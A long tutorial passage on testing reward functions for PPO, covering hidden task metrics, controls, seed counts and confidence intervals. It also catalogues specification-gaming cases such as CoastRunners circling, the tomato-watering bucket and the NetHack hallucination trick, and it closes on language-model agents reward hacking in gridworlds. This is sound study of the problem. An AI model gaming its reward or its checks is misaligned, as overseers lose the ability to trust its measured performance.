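A reward experiment trains policies on a candidate reward and checks whether they do what the designer wants. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, call this the "rollout" method and list it as a common way to evaluate a reward. A careful version has six steps:

1. Predict which behaviour will score best under the reward.
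2. Fix the environment, the PPO settings and the number of training steps.
3. Train several seeds on each candidate reward, and run two controls.
4. Score every trained policy on a task metric that PPO never sees.
5. Watch a sample of episodes and count events such as laps, collisions and idle steps.
6. If the behaviour is wrong, find out whether the reward or the training run is to blame.

### Predicting the behaviour

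Writing down the prediction before the experiment stops the designer from inventing an explanation to fit whatever result appears. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) lists making up hypotheses after seeing the results among the field's common errors.

The prediction should be based on the return of whole episodes. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that experts typically judge how good each state and action is by itself, while PPO maximises total reward. In the talk *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox puts the share of experts who did this at 83 per cent.

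Knox recommends checking that the returns of a few episodes match a ranking everyone agrees on. For example, a parked car is better than one that drives halfway and crashes. If each step of progress gives +1 and a crash gives -1, four steps of driving followed by a crash return +3, while parking returns 0. Of nine published reward functions for autonomous driving that allowed this comparison, seven gave the crash a higher return.

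The same method shows how much risk a reward function allows. Suppose a successful drive returns 10, parking 0 and a crash −50. Driving has a higher expected return than parking as long as the chance of a crash is below 10/60, or one in six. Few designers would accept that much risk, even though the three returns are in the right order.

### The track example

Suppose a simulated car starts on a short track. Driving to the finish takes 20 steps, earns +1 at steps 5, 10, 15 and 20, and earns another +10 at the end. The car can also drive a small loop that brings it back to the start line every 4 steps and earns +1 each time, until the episode stops after 200 steps. With B for the finishing bonus, the two returns are

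$$G_{\text{finish}} = \gamma^5 + \gamma^{10} + \gamma^{15} + (1+B)\,\gamma^{20}, \qquad G_{\text{circle}} = \sum_{k=1}^{50} \gamma^{4k}$$

These formulas discount the first step's reward by gamma, while the earlier definition of the return leaves it undiscounted. Using the earlier definition would divide every total by gamma, which would not change how the totals compare.

| Gamma | Finishing, with a bonus of 10 | Circling | Bonus needed for finishing to win |
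|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.97 | 8.2 | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| 0.99 | 11.7 | 21.1 | 21.5 |
| 0.999 | 13.8 | 45.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 14 | 50 | 46 |

With the original bonus, circling easily beats finishing at the usual gamma of 0.99, but finishing wins at 0.9. The order changes at a gamma of about 0.973. At 0.99, the bonus has to exceed about 21.5 for finishing to win.

Knox suggests calculating how many steps it takes for a reward to lose 90 per cent of its value, which is log 0.1 / log gamma, where gamma is the discount factor. With gamma at 0.9 this is about 22 steps, so the finishing bonus keeps some of its value, but most of the 50 laps add almost nothing to the discounted return. With gamma at 0.99 it is about 229 steps, which is longer than the episode.

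Lowering gamma is a fragile way to fix this reward. If the track were three times as long, with the checkpoints spread out to match, finishing would return only 0.28 at a gamma of 0.9, and circling would still return 1.9.

Whether finishing is better than circling also depends on how the program handles the time limit. If it treats the limit as a true ending, finishing is better at a gamma of 0.99 when the limit is 64 steps or fewer. If it bootstraps at the limit, circling is worth 24.4, as though it went on forever, and the bonus has to exceed 25.5 for finishing to be better.

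While the critic is still untrained, GAE in effect discounts by 0.9405 instead of 0.99. At that discount, finishing has a return of 4.9 and circling has a return of 3.6. PPO could therefore favour finishing early in training and circling later, so the prediction should be about the behaviour expected once the critic is accurate.

Muslimani and colleagues turn such comparisons into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. The designer ranks some episodes, and the coefficient measures how closely that ranking agrees with a ranking of the same episodes by return. If there are no ties, it is the number of pairs of episodes in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If the designer ranks finishing as best, stopping permanently at the second checkpoint as second and circling as worst, the track reward scores −0.33 at a gamma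 of 0.99, because two of the three pairs are reversed. At a gamma of 0.9, it scores 0.33.

In a study of the coefficient, 11 practitioners chose between reward functions. Seeing the coefficient raised their success rate in picking rewards that led to good policies by 41 per cent. The study was small, but calculating the coefficient requires no training and can rule out a bad candidate before PPO runs.

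### Fixing the conditions

If two runs differ in both the reward and the learning rate, the experimenter cannot tell which one caused a difference in behaviour. Everything except the reward should stay the same, including gamma, the reward wrappers, the starting states and the time limit. It helps to write these settings down. In the cybersecurity review by McFadden and colleagues, only 27 of 66 papers fully defined the states, actions, transitions and reward of their environments.

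Every run should have the same number of steps, rather than the same number of episodes, as Patterson and colleagues recommend. On the track, an episode of circling lasts ten times as long as one that finishes, so a budget of 1,000 episodes would give a circling policy 200,000 steps of experience and a finishing policy 20,000.

They also warn against short time limits. On Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, they trained one algorithm with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. The shorter limits made average performance look better and hid most of the variation between runs, because a stuck car could lose only a little reward before the episode ended. A limit much longer than the intended behaviour needs is safer, provided the budget still covers enough episodes.

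### A task metric that PPO never sees

For the track, a reasonable task metric is the share of episodes in which the car crosses the finish line. It measures only the outcome, not how the car drives. The environment's code should compute the metric and log it, without passing it to PPO as a reward or an observation. The designer should choose the metric before training, since it is easy to find one afterwards on which a favourite reward does well.

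*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) built this separation into small environments, each with a visible reward for training and a hidden performance function for scoring. The algorithms A2C and Rainbow learned to earn high reward in four of these environments but scored poorly on the hidden function. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested nine deliberately flawed rewards in the same way in four larger environments, training on the flawed reward and evaluating on the true one.

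Logging the visible and hidden rewards for every seed helps show whether a gap between them is real. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) did this when it tested language-model agents on the gridworlds. In the Absent Supervisor environment, the visible reward averaged 25.8 and the hidden reward 12.3. The averages for individual seeds varied by only about 3.5 around each figure, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. In the Safe Interruptibility environment, the hidden reward was between 40.8 and 41.5 on all five seeds, but the visible reward ranged from −13 to 9. A single seed would therefore have been nearly useless for estimating the visible reward there, though it would have given a good estimate of the hidden one.

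### Watching episodes and counting events

A task metric shows that something is wrong but rarely shows what the problem is. A car that never finishes may be circling, stuck against a wall or standing still, and each problem needs a different change to the reward. PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL* advises watching the agent because learning curves can hide a bug or an exploit.

Watching ten random episodes from each policy is a good start. The episodes with the highest training reward are also worth watching, as are any with a high training reward but a poor task metric. Counting events then shows how common each behaviour is. For the track, the counts might cover laps of the small loop, checkpoints passed, collisions, steps spent standing still, and whether the car finished.

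Automatic detection can help to choose which episodes to review. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) flag episodes in which the ratio of training reward to true reward is far from normal, or the sequence of actions is unusual. On episodes that experts had labelled, their full set of detectors had a precision of 78 per cent and a recall of 82 per cent, so about one flag in five was a false alarm and the detectors missed nearly one in five cases of reward hacking.

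Estimating how often a rare event happens takes many test episodes. *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks*, a guide from the popular reinforcement learning library Stable-Baselines3, suggests 5 to 20, which is enough for a rough average return. But if a policy has no collisions in 20 episodes, its true collision rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 episodes without a collision. These episodes take little compute because testing requires no gradient steps.

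### Two controls

A policy that picks actions at random gives a baseline for the task metric without any learning. On a small grid, such a policy may reach the goal quite often, so a success rate of 30 per cent could be due to chance alone. Patterson and colleagues recall a reviewer who asked for a random baseline in a paper on the card game hearts, because good results against humans and search programs gave no sense of the scale of the scores.

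The other control is a policy trained with PPO on the task metric itself, using the same settings and training budget. It shows whether this setup can learn the task at all. On the track, the policy would get a reward of 1 for crossing the finish line and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the random policy finishes in 2 per cent of episodes. The table gives some possible results.

| Candidate reward | Trained on the task metric | Likely explanation |
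|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | The setup can learn the task, so suspect the reward |
| 5% | 3% | Nothing yet: the settings, budget or observations may be inadequate |
| 88% | 90% | The reward works about as well as the metric |
| 85% | 3% | The reward is useful guidance towards a rare success |
| 0% | 90% | The reward may discourage finishing |

Training on the metric often fails, because a reward given only on success gives PPO nothing to learn from until the policy succeeds by chance. A scripted driver can then serve as the reference. It shows that the task is possible, but not that PPO can learn it.

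The designer should score all the policies on both the training reward and the task metric. If the policy trained on the metric finishes every time but scores 11.7 on the training reward, while the policy trained on the candidate reward circles and scores 21.1, the problem is clearly in the reward.

### A bad reward or a failed run

When a policy behaves badly, the reward may be wrong, or PPO may have failed to find the behaviour that scores best. DeepMind (2020) makes the same distinction, attributing loophole-seeking behaviour to a misspecified task rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm. If the training run caused the problem, changing the reward wastes time and may make a good reward worse.

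Ng (2018), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, gives a simple test with a helicopter that lands worse than a human pilot does. He scores both landings with the training reward:

$$R(T_{\text{human}}) > R(T_{\text{out}})$$

Here T_human is the pilot's flight and T_out is the learned one. If the inequality holds, the algorithm failed to find a better flight that also scores higher. If it does not hold, the reward function scores the worse flight at least as high as the better one and needs to be revised. The pilot's flight only has to be better than the learned one, not the best possible.

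For the track, a short script that drives to the finish can replace the pilot. At a gamma of 0.99, the script's return is 11.7 and that of a policy that learned to circle is 21.1, so the fault is in the reward function, which favours circling over finishing. At a gamma of 0.9, the script's return is 2.5 and the circling policy's is 1.9, so if PPO learned to circle, it failed to find the better behaviour.

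The comparison has to use the same gamma as PPO. Library functions often report something else. For instance, the evaluation function in Stable-Baselines3's *Evaluation Helper* returns the undiscounted sum of rewards. On the track, this sum is 14 for finishing and 50 for circling, whatever gamma is, so using it at a gamma of 0.9 would lead the experimenter to blame the reward for a failure of training.

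The script's rewards should also go through the same wrappers. If a wrapper replaces each reward with its sign, the final 11 points become 1, finishing returns 3.5 at a gamma of 0.99, and no bonus, however large, can make finishing return more than circling. If the wrapper divides by a running standard deviation, the designer should use the divisor's value from the end of training for both policies.

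In a random environment, a behaviour can earn a high return in a single episode by luck. To compare two behaviours, the designer should run both from the same set of starting states and compare their average returns.

The script must also rely only on what the policy can observe. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022) describes an environment with two possible goals, where an agent has to remember which one it has already tried. An agent with memory can earn a return of about 1, but a fixed policy without memory repeats the same path and averages about 0.5. A script with memory would therefore outperform a policy without it, however long the policy trained.

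A clumsy demonstration can make a reward look worse than it is. At a gamma of 0.97, a car that finishes in 20 steps earns a return of 8.2, more than the 7.7 it would earn by circling. A demonstrator who takes 40 steps to finish earns only 4.9, so the reward appears to favour circling.

The opposite mistake, blaming only PPO when the reward is also flawed, is easier to make. Suppose PPO's car stands still and returns 0. The script returns 11.7, so PPO has clearly failed, and the training diagnostics may show why. But the reward could still be flawed, because at a gamma of 0.99 a longer or better-tuned run would probably find circling. The designer should therefore also script and score the bad behaviours that come to mind.

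*Advice for applying Machine Learning*, an earlier set of lecture slides by Ng, adds a check for real machines. If the helicopter flies well in the simulator but badly outside it, the problem is the simulator, and there is no need to compare scores yet.

### Exact answers in tiny environments

Scripts cover only the behaviours that the designer thought of. In an environment with a few thousand states or fewer and known rules, value iteration finds the best possible return without any neural network. It keeps a table with one value per state, starting at zero, and repeatedly replaces every value with the best that any action offers:

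$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

Here s′ is the next state, and the average is over any randomness in the environment.

The rabbit with the shaping reward of +3 for entering B, again with gamma at 0.9, makes a good test.

| Sweep | Value of A | Value of B | Best action in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | Take the carrot |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | Take the carrot |
| 3 | 12 | 10.8 | Go back to A |
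| 4 | 12.72 | 10.8 | Go back to A |
| Limit | 15.79 | 14.21 | Go back to A |

After two sweeps the reward looks fine. On the third, going back to A for another +3 becomes more valuable than the carrot, and the values then rise towards those of pacing forever. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most gamma, so with gamma at 0.99 it can take up to about 460 sweeps to cut the error to 1 per cent of its starting size, which is quick on a small grid.

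Unlike a script, the table shows whether training has found the optimal policy. If PPO's policy returns 12 from A and the best possible return, 15.79, comes from pacing, training has not found the optimum. The designer learns that the reward is bad even though the agent ate the carrot in this run.

A state has to include everything that affects future rewards. If a checkpoint gives a reward only once, the state must include which checkpoints the car has passed. If the episode truly ends at the time limit, the state must also include the time left.

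The comparison of finishing and circling on the track missed a behaviour that depends on the time left. At a gamma of 0.99, the car can circle for 180 steps and then drive to the finish just in time, for a return of 22.3, which beats both circling to the end and finishing at once. PPO could learn to do this only if the policy observes the time. One extra lap lowers the return only if finishing at once returns more than 24.4, which requires a bonus above 25.5 instead of 21.5.

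### How many seeds

The number of seeds needed depends on the question. One run in which the car circles is enough to show that the reward can produce circling. Showing that the reward does not produce circling takes many more runs. If circling occurs in one run in five, there is a 33 per cent chance that it will not appear in any of five runs with different seeds, and it takes 14 seeds to bring that chance below 5 per cent. If it occurs in one run in twenty, it takes 59 seeds.

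When Patterson and colleagues tested an algorithm called DQN on a small navigation task, about 5 per cent of runs failed badly. A batch of ten runs had a 60 per cent chance of containing no failures, in which case both the average and its confidence interval were too optimistic. They conclude that five runs are too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and that even 30 can be too few if the results are heavily skewed.

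The number of seeds needed to compare two rewards depends on the size of the difference in results relative to the spread between seeds. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to choose this number from the risk of seeing a difference that does not exist and the risk of missing one that does. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference with a standard t-test at the 5 per cent level, each reward needs about 6 seeds if the difference is twice the standard deviation, 17 if it equals the standard deviation, and 64 if it is half the standard deviation.

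A sensible plan for a small project is to start with three to five seeds per reward, which is enough to identify a reward that nearly always fails. The remaining candidates can then be run with ten or more seeds. If two candidates still perform similarly after 20 seeds, the difference may be too small to matter.

### Confidence intervals and paired seeds

A 95 per cent confidence interval for the average of n runs is

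$$\bar M \pm t_n \frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

where σ̂ is the standard deviation between runs and t is a multiplier that depends on n. The multiplier is 4.30 for three runs, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten. Each run contributes one number, such as its finishing rate over 100 test episodes. Testing the same policy on more episodes gives a better estimate for that policy, but it doesn't increase n.

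Pairing the seeds can make the comparison much sharper. Suppose five seeds give these finishing rates:

| Seed | Reward A | Reward B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 70% | 8 |
| 2 | 80% | 86% | 6 |
| 3 | 55% | 66% | 11 |
| 4 | 71% | 77% | 6 |
| 5 | 67% | 76% | 9 |
| Average | 67% | 75% | 8 |

The separate intervals for A (55 to 79 per cent) and B (66 to 84 per cent) overlap. The interval for the differences is 5.4 to 10.6 points, so we can say with some confidence that B is better.

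Pairing works only if runs with the same seed share some of the same random variation. Patterson and colleagues advise using separate random number generators for the agent and the environment, so that both runs have the same initial network weights and the same starting states. In a reward experiment, the two policies start to differ after the first update, so the benefit may be smaller than in this example.

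The formula assumes the results roughly follow a bell curve. The alternative is a bootstrap interval, which is unrelated to bootstrapping from the critic. The program draws n results at random from the n runs, allowing repeats, and takes their average. It does this 10,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the averages. Patterson and colleagues recommend this interval as the default, but it cannot account for failures that did not occur in the sample. *Position* (2024) found that some comparisons of algorithms across several environments needed more than 100 seeds for each combination for these intervals to be reliable.

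An average can also describe behaviour that no policy shows. If five cars always finish and five always circle, the average finishing rate is 50 per cent, but no car finishes half the time. With ten or twenty runs, it is easy to show every result and count how many runs ended in each behaviour. A tolerance interval gives the range that most individual runs fall into, but it needs a lot of data. It takes 46 runs for the range between the lowest and highest results to cover 90 per cent of future runs with 95 per cent confidence, whatever the shape of the distribution.

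Trying many rewards and keeping the one with the best score exaggerates how good it is, because that score was probably partly luck. Training again with that reward on fresh seeds gives a fair estimate. With five independent comparisons at the 95 per cent level, the chance of finding at least one false difference is about 23 per cent. The usual correction is to divide the 5 per cent significance threshold by the number of comparisons.

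The designer should not drop seeds whose runs went wrong. When Patterson and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on the half cheetah, they got closest to the published results by keeping only the best 5 of 30 seeds, which they call bad practice. In a reward experiment, the odd runs may be the most informative, since an impossible score may reveal a flaw in the simulator.

### Sampled or most probable actions

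During training, PPO samples each action from the policy's probabilities. During testing, the program can keep sampling or always take the most probable action. Stable-Baselines3 suggests trying the second option because it often performs better, and its evaluation function uses it by default. *Stochastic Policies Deterministic Minds*, a study of Atari games that included PPO, found that more randomness during testing generally made scores less stable, and it advises starting with little or none.

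When testing a reward, the policy should first be evaluated with sampled actions, because PPO improves the return of the stochastic policy, including any accidents that sampling causes. If a car drives close to a wall and sampling sometimes steers it into the wall, the reward needed to discourage those collisions too.

The two methods can give opposite results. Suppose that each time the car reaches the start line, the policy takes the small loop with probability 0.55 and heads for the finish with probability 0.45. With sampled actions, the car drives 1.2 extra laps on average before finishing, so its finishing rate is almost 100 per cent. If it always takes the most probable action, it circles until the time limit, and its finishing rate is zero. A slightly different policy, with the two probabilities swapped, would finish under both methods.

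*Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (2022), a paper on planning, notes that randomness helps a policy escape cycles but "blurs the results". It reports results both with the single best action and with a rule against revisiting states. A reward experiment can similarly test every policy in two ways from the same starting states, by sampling its actions and by always taking the most probable one. If the most probable actions do much worse, the policy may be relying on chance to break a loop, and the observations may be missing something it needs. If they do much better, the reward may be fine and the policy may just need more training to become less random.

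## Behaviours that imperfect rewards have produced

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The training reward was the game's score, which rises when the boat hits targets along the course but not when it makes progress. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would require finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, each time just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the course, yet it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. OpenAI does not name the learning algorithm, and it published the post the year before the PPO paper.

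Circling scored higher because the targets reappear, so a boat that stays near them can keep collecting points. Researchers have since found the same fault in many other rewards, as well as several other kinds of fault.

### Bonuses without a limit

*AI Safety Gridworlds* includes a small version of the CoastRunners problem, called Boat Race, that is simple enough to work out by hand. The track is a ring of eight squares around a wall, and four of them have arrows pointing clockwise. Every step gives a reward of −1, and entering an arrow square in the direction of its arrow adds 3. The hidden task metric is the number of clockwise moves minus the number of anticlockwise ones.

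A boat sailing around the track alternates between arrow squares and plain ones, so its rewards alternate between +2 and −1. A boat that repeatedly steps onto one arrow square and back off gets the same sequence. Over an episode of 100 steps, both boats earn a total reward of 50, but the first scores 100 on the task metric and the second scores 0.

The exploit therefore only ties with the intended behaviour, whatever the discount factor, but A2C and Rainbow still learned to step back and forth. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports that PPO also finds the exploit when it trains on this reward alone. A likely reason is that the loop is easier to learn, because it needs the right action in only two squares, while a lap needs it in all eight. Once the policy acts well in those two squares, moving on to a square where it still acts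 at random lowers its expected return. A tie between the intended behaviour and a simpler one is thus a warning sign that the policy may learn the simpler one.

*AI Finds A Way*, published in August 2026, collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour, 16 of them newly documented by the researchers involved. One comes from a StarCraft II benchmark in which each agent controls one unit in a battle. The benchmark rewarded agents for damaging an enemy's health or shield, but the units of one army, the Protoss, regenerate their shields. The agents learned to leave these units alive, wait for the shields to recover, and damage them again. For example, immediately destroying a unit with 100 points of health and 50 of shield would earn 150, while wearing down its shield ten times would earn 500.

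A reward for exploration can have the same fault. Peter Whidden wanted an agent to explore the game Pokémon Red, so he rewarded it whenever the screen looked different enough from every stored screen. The agent quickly left the starting room, but then stayed in one part of the first town, where the water and flowers were animated and other characters wandered about. Their random combinations kept producing new screens, so the agent could earn rewards more easily there than by walking to the next town. Raising the threshold for novelty solved the problem. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Pleines, Addis and colleagues used PPO to train an agent that played the first several hours of the game. Their experiments also exposed weaknesses in the shaping rewards.

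Even a game's own score can be a poor guide to its goal. In NetHack, a dungeon game, the goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. Success is so rare that researchers usually train agents on the score, which rises for killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there.

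### Wrong weights, wrong concepts and wrong scope

Most of these cases came to light by accident, so they give little idea of how often a faulty reward causes harm. To find out, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested the nine deliberately flawed rewards of *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* in four environments:

- **Traffic:** the policy sets the acceleration of a few automated cars among simulated human drivers.
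- **COVID:** the policy raises, lowers or keeps the level of social distancing rules each day, in a simulated population based on Austin, Texas.
- **Riverraid:** the policy flies a plane over a river in an Atari game.
- **Glucose:** the policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.

They trained the traffic and COVID policies with PPO and the others with different algorithms.

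The rewards had three kinds of fault. A reward with the wrong weights covers everything the designer wants but gives some of it too much or too little weight, for instance by penalising hard acceleration too little. A reward with the wrong concept replaces the goal with a different quantity, such as high average velocity when the goal is short journey times. A reward with the wrong scope measures only part of the environment, such as the traffic near one junction.

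| Environment | Fault in the training reward | Kind | Task metric fell? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Velocity replaces commute time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Velocity measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Health cost too small | Weights | No | No |
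| COVID | Political cost left out | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Penalty for movement too small | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Concept | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost | Concept | Yes | No |

Five of the nine rewards led to a lower task metric as the networks grew, and in four of those the behaviour changed suddenly at some network size. All four were among the six rewards used with PPO. Rewards based on the wrong concepts lowered the task metric in three cases out of four, compared with one out of four for rewards with the wrong weights. This makes sense because a reward with the wrong weights still rewards everything the designer wants. But four examples of each is a small sample, and the experimenters chose the size of each fault.

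In the clearest case, cars on a ramp had to merge onto a busy highway. The designer wanted short average commutes, but the training reward was the average velocity of all the cars. Policies with small networks let the automated cars merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped the automated cars on the ramp, so nobody merged.

An invented example shows why stopping scores higher. Suppose that 20 cars are on the highway and two are on the ramp. If the two merge, all 22 drive at 25 metres per second. If they stop, the 20 highway cars drive at 30 metres per second, which raises the average to 27.3. Merging does better when the measure is the average time a car takes to cover a kilometre. With merging, every car takes 40 seconds. Without it, the highway cars take 33 seconds, but the ramp cars are still waiting when the simulation ends. If the simulation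 lasts 300 seconds, the average is at least about 58 seconds. A few stopped cars lower the average velocity only slightly, but they keep raising the average time for as long as they wait.

The COVID reward favoured few infections and light restrictions but left out political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones did, which stopped outbreaks from growing and kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because strict rules without visible illness could cause public unrest. That judgement depends on the task metric, since a designer who did not care about political cost would call the same policy a success.

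In the glucose task, the training reward was a medical measure of the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and the task metric was the patient's expected cost. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin. An emergency visit was priced at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit would pay for about 4,200 units, but the extra insulin still cost more than the avoided visits saved.

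Leaving a harmful effect out of the reward can also matter on real equipment. *AI Finds A Way* quotes Martin Riedmiller, who helped to train a controller for the magnetic coils that hold the plasma in a fusion reactor. The controller kept the plasma stable, but it used coils meant for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. It had no information about strain, so nothing discouraged it from using those coils. The physicists asked the team not to use that strategy again.

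### What made the faults worse

Pan and colleagues varied the networks' parameter counts by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the environment. As the networks grew, the training reward generally rose, while the task metric fell for the five harmful rewards. The policy and the critic were always the same size, so the experiment cannot show which of the two mattered.

The networks were not large by current standards. For the merging road with the velocity reward, the policy the paper treats as a trustworthy reference has a single hidden layer of four units. For the COVID reward without political cost, the reference policy has two hidden layers of 16 units each. Both are smaller than the two layers of 64 that many PPO programs use by default.

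They also tested three other ways to make an agent more capable, each in one environment:

- **More training steps.** On Riverraid with too small a penalty for movement, the task metric first rose along with the training reward and then fell.
- **Finer actions.** In the traffic simulator, the program rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a chosen step. A smaller step left the training reward about the same and lowered the task metric.
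- **Better observations.** In the COVID simulator, testing more people gave the policy a better picture of the infection rate. The training reward showed no clear change, and the task metric fell slightly.

The table lists the Riverraid reward in the first result as harmless, but this held only for larger networks, not for longer training. The other two results are weaker evidence that more capable agents exploit a reward more, because the agent didn't earn more of the training reward in either case.

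A reward can correlate strongly with the task metric and still cause harm. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two over 30 episodes, once very early in training and once when the training reward was at its highest. Most of the harmful rewards had a strong positive correlation with the task metric, which was lower at the second measurement but still high. Only the velocity reward on the merging road had a negative correlation, and it led to some of the worst reward hacking. Checking that the two measures agree on untrained policies therefore rules out only the most obvious faults.

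The researchers also tried to detect bad policies without using the task metric, by comparing a policy's action probabilities with those of a trusted reference policy in the states that the new policy visited. They scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. One detector scored 89 per cent on a highway bottleneck task but 45 per cent on the COVID task. Another scored 88 per cent on the COVID task but 57 per cent on the merging-road task whose reward had the wrong scope. No detector worked on every task, and even the high scores are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 policies.

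Researchers now often use the traffic and COVID simulators to test methods for mitigating reward hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) both use them.

### When a faulty reward did no harm

The second Riverraid reward was based on the wrong concept, yet larger networks trained on it scored higher in the game. It rewarded the agent for staying alive and penalised shooting, while the task metric was the game's score, which comes largely from destroying enemies. Larger networks shot less often, but they also steered better and survived much longer, so they earned more points for passing checkpoints.

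Some of the agents were an exception to this result because they found a bug that stops the plane at the start of the level while the game keeps running. A plane that never moves cannot crash and does not need to shoot, so it does very well under this reward. An average over many policies can look fine even when a few of them do nothing useful.

### Rewards that check for a sign of success

Some rewards measure something that normally accompanies success but can also occur without it. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a robot arm that had to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. The arm turned the red block upside down instead, which is much easier than stacking and raises the bottom face just as far if both blocks are the same height.

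Human judgements, like formulas, can reward the wrong behaviour. In another experiment, people watched video clips of a simulated robot hand and judged in which clip the hand came closer to grasping an object. They saw the scene from only one angle, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which made it look as if the hand was holding the object. A real grasp would have earned the same approval, but it requires fine control of the fingers.

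In the tomato-watering environment of *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the agent waters plants by walking over them, and each plant has a 3 per cent chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of plants that look watered. On one square, the agent has a bucket over its head and every plant looks watered. An agent that waters the plants will usually have a few dry ones, so standing on that square earns more reward. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to do this.

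*AI Finds A Way* includes a case from Minecraft, where OpenAI trained an agent to make tools. The agent received a reward for each new item that appeared in its inventory. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, a useless version of the item appears there without using up any materials. The agent learned this trick for the crafting table, which it needed to make a pickaxe, so it never got any further. When the researchers kept the same reward but started from a different network, trained on the first few minutes of human games, the agent made real tables. They suspect that it already knew the basic steps too well to learn the trick.

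*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used PPO to train agents on a NetHack task that gives a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. No earlier method had made real progress on the task without human demonstrations. *Motif* added a second reward, derived from a language model's ratings of which game messages suggested progress. With both rewards, the agent earned the task reward in about 30 per cent of episodes, but it almost never left the first level.

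An agent that was supposed to reach a character called the Oracle learned to wait, often for thousands of turns, until it met a monster called a yellow mould, then kill it and eat the corpse. Eating the corpse makes the player hallucinate, so that other monsters take on random appearances. The agent then stayed close to a monster without attacking it. If the monster happened to look like the Oracle, the program recorded a success, because it checked only what the neighbouring character looked like. Surviving on the first level was hard, but far easier than reaching the Oracle.

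The fault was in the Oracle reward, but agents trained on that reward alone never found this exploit because they were not good enough at the game to reach either the Oracle or the hallucination. The second reward seemed harmless by itself and encouraged careful, human-like play, which gave the agent the skills to exploit the first. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the instructions to the language model without really changing their meaning, the agent learned to go down and find the real Oracle. A reward that has caused no trouble with a weak agent may still have a serious fault, which a small change elsewhere can expose.

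### Loopholes in the simulator

In other cases the reward was reasonable and the fault was in the environment. *AI Finds A Way* describes two teams of agents playing hide-and-seek among movable walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight. The first version of the play area had no boundary, so the hiders picked up a wall and kept running away with it. After the researchers enclosed the area, the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes to get into the hiders' shelters. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground. The hiders learned to push ramps through the outer wall, out of the seekers' reach.

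The StarCraft II benchmark had a loophole too. In early experiments without shaping rewards, the agents' reward kept rising, and the researchers assumed that they were learning to fight. Jakob Foerster recalls that when the team looked at the behaviour, the agents had learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units. The simulator then handed the units to the game's built-in player, which was fairly good at winning battles. The team had to watch the episodes to discover this, because the battles really were won and neither the training reward nor a win rate would have revealed the problem.

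A learned simulator gives an agent even more opportunities for such tricks. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the game Doom, then trained an agent inside the imitation to dodge fireballs. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from ever completing a fireball. This scored highly in the imitation but would fail in the real game, because it relied on the network's wrong predictions.

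### Language models on the same gridworlds

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (June 2026), Çağatan and Zhao gave language models text versions of the gridworlds. Four models first played without any training on the task. Each prompt showed the grid and listed the possible moves, but did not mention a goal or reward.

The models often did better on the visible reward than on the hidden task metric. In the tomato environment, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 on the visible reward and 3.4 on the hidden one. In Boat Race, after about 36 steps, it began stepping on and off one arrow square and continued even after describing this back-and-forth movement in its written reasoning, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed almost perfect laps.

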